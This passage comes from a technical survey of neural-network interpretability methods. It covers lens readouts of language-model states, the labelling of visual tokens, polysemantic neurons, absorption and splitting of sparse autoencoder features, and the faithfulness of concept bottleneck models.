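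Overall agreement with the output is also a poor check. Wang and Reid used the lens to map a state 39 layers ahead in Qwen3.6-27B, a model without loops. Across texts, such readouts matched the model's top output token only 2 percent of the time. Yet when the prompt asked about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, which requires the model to identify Italy, the lens still recovered "Italy". They recommend judging a lens by whether it recovers specific concepts that the state is known to contain and whether interventions along its directions have the expected effect.

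### One token, several meanings

Even a perfect lens can mislead, because it can only label states with tokens from the model's vocabulary. For example, if a model splits "photosynthesis" into the tokens "photo" and "synthesis", a state that is about to produce the word gets the label "photo", which suggests pictures rather than plants.

He and colleagues study the related problem of a token with several meanings. Given the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the small model Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 points above "insect". A reader can guess that "bug" here means a software bug, but the score alone doesn't show this, because W has one row for both meanings of "bug".

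Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of W instead of on the model's states. It approximates each row as an average row plus a few feature directions:

w(v) = μ + z₁(v)d₁ + z₂(v)d₂ + … + r(v),

where v is a token, zᵢ(v) is the weight of feature i in its row, and r(v) is the part left unexplained. The difference between two scores then splits into one contribution per feature. If h is the state as it reaches W,

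(w(bug) − w(insect))·h = Σᵢ (zᵢ(bug) − zᵢ(insect))(dᵢ·h) + remainder.

In the programmer example, the features contribute 20.43 and the remainder −0.06. The largest contributions come from features related to software defects.

To see whether this works more generally, He and colleagues tested 20 ambiguous words in texts where the intended meaning was known. For each meaning, they chose the eight features that best distinguished it in one group of texts, then used them to identify the meaning in new texts. The average accuracy was 90 percent, compared with 41 percent when they chose the features using shuffled labels and 96 percent when they used the model's full state. So the state contains information about the meaning that is missing from the top token in the readout.

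The features reintroduce some of the earlier problems. He and colleagues describe each feature by listing tokens whose rows use it heavily, so people still have to infer a concept from a few words. Two autoencoders can also divide the same score differently. And the approximated rows aren't always close enough to replace W. In one Gemma 4 model, using them preserved the top token for only a third of states.

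### Comparing states with words in context

Another method is to compare a state with other states instead of with vocabulary words. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) developed this approach in *LATENTLENS* for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In these models, an image encoder turns each patch of the picture into a vector, and a small network converts that vector into one the language model can process like a word. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens, although no word corresponds to them.

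LatentLens first runs about three million image captions through the language model and stores the states it produces at several layers. To label a visual token, it finds the stored states with the highest cosine similarity and returns their words along with the captions they came from. A patch showing a building might get "stories" from a caption about a building with many stories, which makes it clear that the word means floors. The captions also let the method reassemble words that the model splits, such as "belfry", which one model breaks into "b", "elf" and "ry".

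Krojer and colleagues compared this with two methods that use single tokens. One was the logit lens. The other, an input-embedding lens, finds the nearest vector in the matrix that turns words into vectors at the start of the model. GPT-5 saw the image with the patch marked, along with the top five labels from one method, and judged whether any of them fit. Averaged over 15 models and the layers studied, the share of visual tokens with a fitting label was

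| Method | Share judged interpretable |
|---|---|
| LatentLens | 68% |
| Input-embedding lens | 32% |
| Logit lens | 24% |

A tuned lens did no better than the logit lens. A study that used only the logit lens could therefore have concluded that most visual tokens have no meaning we can put into words, when much of that result came from the method.

One reason for the gap is that the logit lens tends to return the word that would come next. For an image containing the written word "couch", it returned "potato", while LatentLens returned "couch". Another reason is that visual tokens resemble states from the middle of the language model even before its first layer, but both older methods compare them with vectors from the model's input or output.

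The 68 percent figure depends on lenient scoring. A label counted if it described the patch, something conceptually related or something elsewhere in the image, and each method had five tries. The judge agreed substantially, but not perfectly, with people on 1,020 examples. The captions describe photographs, which makes them an unusually suitable list of candidates. All the methods were scored the same way, so the difference between them is more informative than any single percentage, but that difference varies across models. In two of the larger models LatentLens reached only 33 to 35 percent, and in another the input-embedding lens reached 70 percent. Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the labels predict how the models behave.

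A higher share isn't always better, because some visual tokens may have nothing to label. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) also used an input-embedding lens in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* and found it identified objects better than the logit lens in early and middle layers. But they report that about 40 percent of visual tokens carry no information specific to the image. Some of these were nearly identical across a thousand different pictures. The lens still labeled them, with "igh" and "jav" as the nearest tokens. Removing them left the model's performance unchanged.

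Those two labels are obviously meaningless, but an empty token could just as easily have been nearest to "dog". Comparing labels across unrelated images is a simple way to detect empty tokens, since a token that gets the same label for every image can't carry information about the image.

### Do the middle layers work in English?

The choice of lens matters most when researchers draw large conclusions from the words it returns. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens returned the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. They suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" before it translates the result. Wendler and colleagues had reported English representations in the middle layers of other models in 2024.

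He and colleagues reply that the language of the words a lens returns depends on the text used to build it. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK and applied two Jacobian lenses to the same state. The lens built on English text returned "London", and the one built on Chinese text returned 伦敦, the Chinese name. They repeated the comparison for 80 prompts on another open model, Ministral-3-8B. The table gives the share of prompts for which two lenses returned different top tokens.

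| Text used to build the two lenses | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and different English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and different Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

Replacing the passages with others in the same language made little difference, so the disagreement isn't just sampling error. On Qwen, the lenses split cleanly by language for 39 of the 80 prompts, with the English-built lens returning mostly Latin script and the Chinese-built lens mostly Chinese script. This split was less common when each lens used 300 passages instead of 100. The original study used 1,000, so its readouts may depend less on the choice of text, but nobody has shown that the dependence disappears.

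The text behind the lens can't be the whole explanation, because the logit lens uses no such text and also returned "big" or "large" for the Chinese prompt on Sonnet 4.5. But the logit lens does depend on the model's vocabulary. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) note in *The Latin Substrate* that Llama 3 splits characters of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, into single-byte tokens, which makes the logit lens's output fragmentary. If English words have their own tokens and Hindi words don't, the lens can return an English word simply because the vocabulary has no token for the right Hindi word.

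Words in Latin letters don't have to be English, either. Gurgurov and colleagues had an older Llama model rewrite the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari. In the model's later layers, the logit lens returned "ka", "adu" and "va", pieces of the word's pronunciation in Latin letters. They found the same pattern in other models and with other target scripts, including Arabic and Greek. An English-speaking reader could mistake these fragments for noise or for evidence that the model was using English. Gurgurov and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zhong and colleagues, in which Japanese models switched between English and Japanese in their middle layers depending on the target language.

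The best evidence for the English reading is an intervention by Gurnee and colleagues. When they replaced the lens vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the Chinese answer changed to 长 ("long"). This shows that the English-labeled directions affect the answer, but not that they are specifically English. In the London example, He and colleagues found that the same feature of the unembedding matrix contributed most to both "London" and 伦敦. Across the 80 Qwen prompts at that layer, the two lenses returned different top tokens 51 percent of the time, yet the same feature was dominant 75 percent of the time. If "big" and 大 overlap in a similar way, replacing the English vector would also replace part of the Chinese one.

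These findings are consistent with middle layers that represent concepts shared across several languages, with the lens and the vocabulary determining which language the label is in. The representations themselves could still be biased toward English. Errors that only English could explain would be stronger evidence of that bias. For example, Chinese and French each have separate words for a riverbank and a bank that holds money. If a model often confused the two when translating between those languages, the confusion would probably come from English.

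## Units that one word cannot describe

Most labeling methods give each unit a single word or phrase. A single label can't describe a polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated concepts. If a neuron fires equally on cats and cars, the label "cat" covers only half of the images that activate it. A word broad enough for both, such as "object", also covers thousands of things that don't activate it.

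### More concepts than neurons

Concepts may share neurons because of superposition, which Chiaburu and colleagues describe as using overlapping directions to store more concepts than there are neurons. A layer with n neurons can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but many more if they may overlap slightly. When there are more concepts than neurons, some concepts must share a neuron. For example, if a layer has two neurons and each of three concepts activates at least one of them, some neuron must respond to at least two concepts.

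The overlap does little harm when few concepts are present at once. If the directions for "cat" and "car" have an inner product of 0.1, a cat raises the activation of the "car" direction by 0.1, compared with 1 for a car. But if twenty such concepts appear together, they can raise the "car" activation by 2.

A neuron can also seem polysemantic because the list of labels lacks the right word. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found a neuron that responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes. These all have vertical rails, but the image annotations had no label for rails. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, therefore treat polysemanticity as relative to human vocabulary. They define a concept as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate a neuron form a concept, even if we have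 no word for it.

### The average of a cat and a car

Methods such as SemanticLens, which average the embeddings of a neuron's top images, can return a label that fits none of those images. Suppose that "cat" has the embedding (1, 0), "car" (0, 1) and "horse" (0.71, 0.71), and that a neuron fires equally on cats and cars but never on horses. Half of its top images have the embedding (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), so their average is (0.5, 0.5). The cosine similarity of this average is 0.71 with both "cat" and "car" but 1 with "horse", so the neuron gets the label "horse" with a perfect score. Adding more images doesn't help, because the average stays the same.

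A short average embedding is a warning sign that the images differ. The average would have length 1 if all the images had the same embedding, but here its length is 0.71. The squared length, 0.5, equals the average similarity over all pairs of images, since half of the pairs have similarity 1 and half have similarity 0. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a monosemanticity score, which is this average similarity with more weight on images that activate the unit strongly. The label's score doesn't reveal the problem, because cosine similarity ignores length.

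CLIP-Dissect's scoring rule does not choose "horse" in this example. If each top image has a weight of 0.98, "cat" loses about 0.05 points on each cat photograph and 3.9 on each car photograph, for an average of 2.0. "Horse" loses 2.6 on every photograph. Without the correction for common words, the rule chooses "cat" or "car", whichever fits slightly better. Either label describes half of the photographs but does not indicate that it leaves out the other half.

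### When the top images show only one meaning

The top images may not show every meaning of a neuron. If it fires strongly on one concept and more weakly on another, images of the first can take all the top places. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so two classes are enough to fill the top hundred. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a ResNet-50 neuron whose strongest activations come from snow and skiing and whose weaker ones come from dogs and similar animals, but the older methods found only the snow.

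Weaker activations would matter less if they had little effect on the network. To check, Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The table gives the share of a neuron's total impact that comes from its most activating images, averaged over all the neurons tested.

| Images included | Share of total impact |
|---|---|
| top 15, as in MILAN | 0.26% |
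| top 100, as in CLIP-Dissect | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10% |
| top 10% | 31% |
| top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top hundred matters almost eight times as much as an average image, but a hundred images are only 0.2 percent of the set. A label chosen from them is therefore based on less than 2 percent of what the neuron does. The totals include many tiny changes, both helpful and harmful, so fully describing the weak activations may not be worth the trouble for every neuron.

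### A meaning that changes with the dataset

A neuron's top examples also depend on the dataset they are drawn from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows this using the sentences that most activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most to historical events, often in sentences that began with a date. In novels, its top sentences described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

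This was typical. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences from a dataset for 80 percent of the neurons checked, compared with 14 percent for random sets of sentences. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons, at 82 percent.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the layout of BERT's sentence embeddings. Each dataset occupies its own region, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbors with a common theme, but the theme differs between regions. Some meanings do carry over between datasets. For about 6 percent of the neuron-word pairs they tested, the word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, as the neuron's activation rose, both in novels and in Wikipedia passages. That is roughly twice the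 share expected if the trends in the two datasets were unrelated.

Later work found the same dependence in vision models, where CLIP-Dissect's accuracy on known neurons halved when the probing images changed from ImageNet to CIFAR-100. Zhang, Lin and colleagues explain more generally that a unit may be active on exactly the examples in a dataset that fit its label, yet its active region can extend into parts of the space where that dataset has no examples. A new dataset may have many examples there, and the old label provides no evidence about them.

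### Neurons that respond to something missing

Some neurons need a label that includes what must be absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can build such a neuron with one positive and one negative connection. For example, suppose a neuron computes

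activation = max(0, setter − spaniel),

where "setter" and "spaniel" are the activations of two earlier neurons that detect features of these dogs. The top images all show setters, so the neuron gets the label "Irish setter". They can't show that a spaniel's snout would switch it off.

Hesse and colleagues suggest also looking for the inputs that give the neuron its lowest value. This value has to be measured before negative numbers are replaced with zero, because afterwards an image that suppresses the neuron looks the same as one that is irrelevant to it. They found that ImageNet classifiers use absences, especially to tell similar classes apart.

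### Describing a neuron with several concepts

Longer labels can describe some of these units better. Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection by combining its annotated concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts with the single concepts that have the highest IoU, adds one more concept to each, keeps the ten best formulas and repeats. In a network that classifies scenes, Network Dissection had labeled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts reached 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields other than football fields.

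Across the 512 units of that layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per unit to 0.099 with up to ten. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination, while 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Ten units had learned something narrower than any annotated concept, such as water that isn't blue.

Allowing longer formulas makes a chance match more likely. The score can't fall when the maximum length rises, because the search can always keep a shorter formula. With about 1,100 concepts, there are roughly 5 × 10³⁴ ways to write a formula of length ten. With 10,000 images, the accuracy guarantee from the section on sampling error would weaken from 0.026 for a list of 20,000 words to 0.065 for these formulas. Formulas can also be hard to read. And as Hesse and colleagues point out, NOT in a formula means only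 that the neuron's active areas and the concept don't overlap in the data, not that the concept suppresses the neuron.

These formulas still describe only the highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) fits a separate formula to each of several activation ranges. Oikarinen and Weng count five ranges and 15 concepts per neuron and consider such explanations too complicated to understand easily.

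Their own method, Linear Explanations, predicts the whole range with a weighted sum:

s(x) = w₁ p(c₁ | x) + w₂ p(c₂ | x) + …,

where p(c | x) is the probability that image x shows concept c, taken from annotations or estimated with SigLIP. The neuron that fires on cats and cars would get 1 × "cat" + 1 × "car". The method adds one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would barely improve the fit.

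On photographs not used to choose the labels, Linear Explanations' predictions for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14 percent of the variation. In a harder test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced each neuron's activations with the predictions and measured how much the network's loss changed. Perfect predictions would score 1, and always predicting the neuron's average would score 0. Linear Explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02, so even the longer labels miss most of what these neurons contribute.

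A weighted sum can't describe every neuron either. If a neuron fires only when a cat and a car appear together, "cat AND car" describes it exactly, but a weighted sum predicts some activation for a cat alone.

### Leaving neurons unlabeled

Another fix is to give no label when none fits, as FALCON does in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023). It counts a neuron as explainable if its activation exceeds a cutoff, chosen separately for each model, on more than ten images. About 20 percent of neurons qualified. This figure measures how many neurons fire strongly often enough, not how many have a clear meaning. For some neurons that qualified, the images that activated them most had no visible connection to one another.

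FALCON's criteria also reject neurons that are easy to label. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) tested FALCON on the first 100 neurons in the final layer of ResNet-50, where every neuron stands for a known class. FALCON labeled only 11 of them, while the paper's own method labeled 99. In *CoSy*, FALCON's original settings left fewer than 50 explainable neurons to test.

Kalibhat and colleagues recovered more of the network by labeling groups of neurons. In one model, neuron 763 responds to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, while neuron 1927 responds to rockets and morel mushrooms. Images that strongly activate both neurons show morel-like textures. Images that strongly activate 763 and a third neuron, 1007, show coral reefs. These labels are clearer, but they describe combinations of neurons, so neuron 763 still has no good label of its own. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about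 2.1 million pairs, and their method, FALCON, considers only groups that are strongly active together on some image.

### SAE features that split

The remaining repair is to label SAE features instead of neurons, but these features don't always match the concepts we have words for.

One mismatch is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has several in a larger one. For example, "math" may split into "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features for words that start with L, one for uppercase L and one for lowercase. Splitting does little harm if the candidate labels are specific enough, but if the list has only the broader term, both features get the same label and each fires on only part of what it covers.

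Two features with the same label can also differ in ways that a more specific word wouldn't capture. Ro and colleagues, who warned that a "dog" feature may respond only to fur, developed a test for such differences. They crop an image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compare where the feature is active in the area the crops share. If the location stays the same, the feature depends mainly on local detail, and if it moves, the feature depends on the wider picture. When they removed features from CLIP's embeddings, they found that the local features mainly carried fine spatial detail and the context-dependent ones carried the structure of the whole scene.

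Larger SAEs can't always separate concepts, even in principle. Zhang, Lin and colleagues show this for the standard type, in which each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose that poodles lie at positions 0 and 2 on a line and another breed lies at 1. Any feature active at both 0 and 2 is also active at 1. Requiring several such features to be active at once doesn't help, because each of them is also active at 1.

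### A feature with a hole in it

Feature absorption is harder to notice. A feature seems to track a concept, but it doesn't fire on some examples because a narrower feature fires in its place. In an SAE for Gemma 2, a small open language model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on words starting with S. It detects these words with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Another feature, which responds to forms of "short", fires instead.

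The "short" feature carries the missing information. Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's states to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the main feature normally does, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

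SAE training encourages this arrangement because it penalizes active features. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for everything else about "short". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. The model's state on "short" is p + c, which the SAE can represent in two ways.

| | Features active on "short" | Total activation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | p and c | 2 | 0 |
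| Absorption | (p + c)/√2 | 1.41 | 0 |

Absorption reproduces the state just as well with one active feature instead of two. This is possible because "short" always starts with S, so c never occurs without p. In a simulation with four artificial concepts, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with a broader one, the broader concept's feature stopped firing on those cases, which made up a fifth of the broader concept's occurrences.

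In the simulation, the broader feature's direction remained correct, so a nearest-text label based on it would describe the direction accurately but be wrong about which inputs activate the feature. Top examples wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they show only cases where the feature fires. Finding it requires testing specific examples of the concept, such as "short", that have features of their own.

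Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so adding features doesn't solve the problem. Their counts are probably too low, because they included only cases where the main feature did not activate at all and one other feature had clearly taken its place.

Grandien and colleagues found absorption in vision SAEs too, along with a softer form. A "tennis" feature should be active whenever a "tennis racket" feature is, and stronger evidence for the racket should usually come with stronger evidence for tennis. In soft absorption, the "tennis" feature remains active but weakens as the "tennis racket" feature strengthens. A test that checks only whether a feature is active would miss this.

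The narrower features can also disappear into the broader one. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this is cheaper in a simplified model. Suppose k related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are present at once. Each consists of a shared "fruit" direction plus a part of its own with length α. If every active feature costs λ, separate features cost kλ and leave no error. A single "fruit" feature costs λ but leaves an error of kα². It is cheaper when λ + kα² < kλ, or

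λ > α²k/(k − 1).

For three fruits with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. The same SAE method can therefore produce either one "fruit" feature or a separate feature for each fruit, depending on how strongly training penalizes active features.

### How interpretable are vision SAEs?

The newest broad test, by Chiaburu and colleagues, suggests that there is no simple answer. They trained three types of SAE on the patch embeddings of three vision models, using three image datasets, for 27 combinations. They measured how well each SAE reproduced the embeddings, the monosemanticity scores of its features, and how well a language model's descriptions predicted the features' activations. The table gives the averages for each type of SAE over its nine combinations.

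| Type of SAE | Variation reproduced | Monosemanticity score | Correlation of predicted and real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| Top-K | 94% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 95% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three types reproduce the embeddings almost equally well, so this common measure is of little use for judging whether people can understand the features. The other two measures give different answers about which type is best. Matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time to explain whatever remains of the embedding, has the lowest monosemanticity score but the descriptions that best predict activations. The last column is more relevant for judging labels because it tests whether a description predicts a unit's behavior, and a unit can respond to similar images even if its description misses what they share.

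The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SAE type, because the SAEs also differed in sparsity. About half of the features were active at a time in the standard SAEs, which were therefore hardly sparse, compared with a fifth in the Top-K SAEs and fewer than 1 percent in the matching-pursuit SAEs. The predictions also relied on captions of small image patches, many of them generic, so a low correlation may reflect a poor caption rather than a feature without a clear meaning.

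## Concept bottlenecks: do the scores measure what they are named after?

Unlike the methods so far, which name units after training, a concept bottleneck model assigns the names before training. It has one unit for each concept on a list, learns to detect those concepts, and predicts the class from the concept scores alone. If training works, each unit measures the concept it is named after.

### Bottlenecks trained on human labels

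Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the design its current name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and used it to grade knee X-rays and identify birds. The first part of the model, g, turns an image x into concept scores, and the second, h, turns the scores into a prediction, ŷ = h(g(x)). The X-ray model uses ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The bird model uses 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as black wings, to tell 200 species apart. People had annotated all these concepts, so g could learn from their labels.

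The final classifier h can learn either from people's labels or from g's scores. If h learns from the labels, it picks up the true relation between concepts and classes, so wrong scores lead to wrong predictions. If h learns from the scores, it can adapt to them even if they measure something other than the concepts they are named after.

On the birds, both versions misclassified about 24 percent of photographs, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network. A third version, which trained both parts together, misclassified 20 percent. The concept predictions were wrong about 3 percent of the time. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network.

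Concept bottlenecks are appealing because a person can inspect and correct the concepts. If the model scores a bone spur as present but a radiologist recognizes it as an artifact, she can change that score and see whether the grade changes. Koh and colleagues point out that such corrections are meaningful only if the scores match the true concepts.

### Where the text comes in

Few datasets have concept labels, so later designs get them from models that connect images with text.

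Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a bottleneck to a network that has already been trained and leave the network itself unchanged. Each concept gets a direction c in the network's activation space. If a(x) is the network's activation vector for image x, the concept's score is

s(x) = a(x)·c / |c|².

In one version, c comes from a linear classifier trained to separate 50 images that show the concept from 50 that don't. c is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and the text is only a name for it. In the other version, the network is CLIP's image encoder and c is CLIP's embedding of a word such as "stripes", so the score is closeness to the text.

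The text version reached 60 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 52 percent for concepts learned from pictures and 70 percent without a bottleneck. Some of its lead over the picture version may come from having 527 concepts instead of 170. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable on specialized concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in melanomas.

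The final classifier h can correct for the offset that the modality gap adds to these scores, but a person can't tell from a score of 0.24 for "stripes" whether the image has stripes.

Label-free bottlenecks, from Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, work with networks other than CLIP. The language model GPT-3 lists features of each class. A filter removes any name whose text embedding is too close to that of a class or of another concept. CLIP then scores every training image against every remaining name, which gives the same table that CLIP-Dissect uses. A new layer learns to reproduce the table, with one unit per concept. For each unit, training maximizes

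sim = cos(q³, p³),

where q lists the unit's activations on the training images and p lists CLIP's scores for the concept. Both lists are first rescaled to have average 0 and standard deviation 1. Cubing every entry gives more weight to the images with the highest values. So CLIP-Dissect's way of choosing a label becomes a way of training a unit to fit one.

The method drops concepts whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45. This removes units that don't reproduce CLIP's scores, but it can't detect CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP gives "boat" a high score on every picture of water, a unit that does the same will pass.

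Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) object in *VLG-CBM* that such scores often don't match the image, and that the concept lists include things no image can show, such as "loud music". They use Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around the parts of an image that match given phrases. A concept counts as present if the detector's confidence in at least one of its boxes exceeds a cutoff, and the bottleneck learns from these yes-or-no labels. The labels still depend on how closely the image matches the text, but the detector now compares each phrase with parts of the image.

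For each training image, the detector looks only for concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. If "striped" isn't on the list for cushions, a striped cushion gets the label "not striped". The labels therefore depend partly on the image's class, not only on what the image shows.

### What would make a score faithful

Classification accuracy, which developers usually use to judge these models, is weak evidence that the scores match their names, because h adapts to the scores it gets. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 85 percent accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet with random strings of letters as the concepts.

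Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore examine the concept scores directly. They call g faithful if its parameters minimize

E[L(g(x), c(x))],

where c(x) is the list of true concept labels for image x, L measures the mismatch between scores and labels, and the average is over the images on which the model will be used. If g is flexible enough, each score is then the probability that the concept is present, given the image.

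This standard is relative to the information the underlying network keeps. If the network discards color, the best possible score for "red" is the same for every image, so a score can be faithful and still be useless. If a score is unfaithful, however, a better one is always possible.

Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two reasons why g can fail. One is covariate shift, where the pictures used to learn a concept differ from the pictures in the task. "Striped" may mean the same thing for fabric samples and birds, but a direction that separates striped fabric from plain may not separate striped birds from plain ones.

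To estimate this risk, they train a classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart from the network's activations. If its error rate is ε, the distance between the sets is about

d = 2(1 − 2ε).

The value of d is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake. A result from learning theory then bounds the concept error on the task by the sum of the error on the concept pictures, d/2, a term for sampling error, and the combined error of the best g for both sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat the last term as negligible because the concept means the same in both sets. That is a strong assumption, since a shared meaning doesn't guarantee that a single direction works for both.

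The bound is often too loose to be a useful guarantee. With ε = 0.05, d/2 is already 0.9, and an error rate can't exceed 1. But d is still useful for comparing sources of concept pictures, and computing it requires no concept labels for the task.

### Why some label errors cancel out

The other cause is errors in labels made by a model such as CLIP. Their effect depends on whether they are related to the network's activations. The argument is simplest for a single concept with score w·a, where a is the activation vector and w is a list of weights learned by minimizing squared error. Let c be the true label and c̃ the model-made one. Training on c̃ ends when

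E[(w·a − c̃)a] = 0.

To see whether the same weights are also best for the true labels, we replace c̃ with c. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient of the true error is

E[(w·a − c)a] = E[(w·a − c̃)a] + E[(c̃ − c)a] = E[(c̃ − c)a].

The weights are therefore best for the true labels only if, for every entry of a, the product of label error and activation averages to zero. This holds if the labels are all correct, or if their errors are unrelated to the activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the same condition for a broad family of losses, including the usual one for yes-or-no labels.

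Suppose a labeler reports a boat whenever a picture shows water, and one neuron has activation 1 on pictures with water and 0 on all others. If a fifth of the pictures show water without a boat, the label error is 1 on those pictures, and the average product of label error and activation is 0.2. Training on true labels would reduce this neuron's weight in the "boat" score, but training on the labeler's output doesn't. More pictures of the same kind don't help, because the average stays at 0.2.

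If errors of +1 and −1 are equally common whatever the activations are, the products of error and activation cancel. Random flips don't quite meet this condition, because a flip can only lower the label where the concept is present and raise it where the concept is absent. But they do little harm. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. The scores move toward 0.5, but a cutoff of 0.5 still separates the two cases.

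### The Elements experiment

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements, a dataset of artificial pictures in which every object has a shape, a color and a texture. They trained a small network on pictures of several objects, then added bottlenecks for the simpler task of naming a single object, such as a red striped square. Random guessing would be right one time in 36.

Each bottleneck was tested with two final classifiers. One learned from the bottleneck's scores, as usual. The other applied the true rule, which says that an object that is red, striped and square is a red striped square, so it works only if the scores measure what their names suggest. The first four bottlenecks in the table were trained on various kinds of correctly labeled pictures, and the others on task pictures with imperfect labels. DINOv3 is another model that can match images with text.

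| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on training data | Concept accuracy on the task | Learned classifier | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels with 25% random errors | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
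| Labels from CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier was almost perfect every time, so its accuracy did not reveal the failures. The bottleneck trained on abstract patterns recognized concepts well in such patterns, but the true rule, when applied to its scores, classified only 21 percent of the objects correctly.

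The random errors in the training labels did almost no harm. The bottleneck agreed with only 75 percent of those labels because the other 25 percent were wrong. But with CLIP's labels, the true rule was right only 54 percent of the time, and with Grounding DINO's labels it was barely better than guessing.

Grounding DINO's result is compatible with its 85 percent concept accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that it labeled a few concepts perfectly, including "triangle" and "blue", but often failed to detect others. These misses lower accuracy only slightly, because most concepts are absent from any one picture. If there were ten concepts and every object had three, answering "absent" every time would be 70 percent accurate but would never identify an object.

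Conversely, the bottleneck trained on pictures where all the objects shared a concept had a concept accuracy of only 70 percent, yet the true rule got 99 percent. A likely reason is that its scores were on the wrong scale. If every color score is too high, several colors will pass a fixed cutoff, although the correct one may still score highest.

Two other measures were less informative. The first was the cosine similarity between each learned concept direction and the direction learned from true labels. It averaged 0.02 both for Grounding DINO's labels and for the labels with random errors, even though the latter led to nearly perfect scores. Very different directions can probably produce similar scores on these pictures, so a low similarity doesn't prove that a score is wrong.

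The other measure, the average correlation between label errors and activations, was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is the best labeler by this criterion, although the true rule did far worse with its labels than with the others. The correlation can show that errors are systematic, but it seems a poor way to rank labelers.

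### Results on photographs

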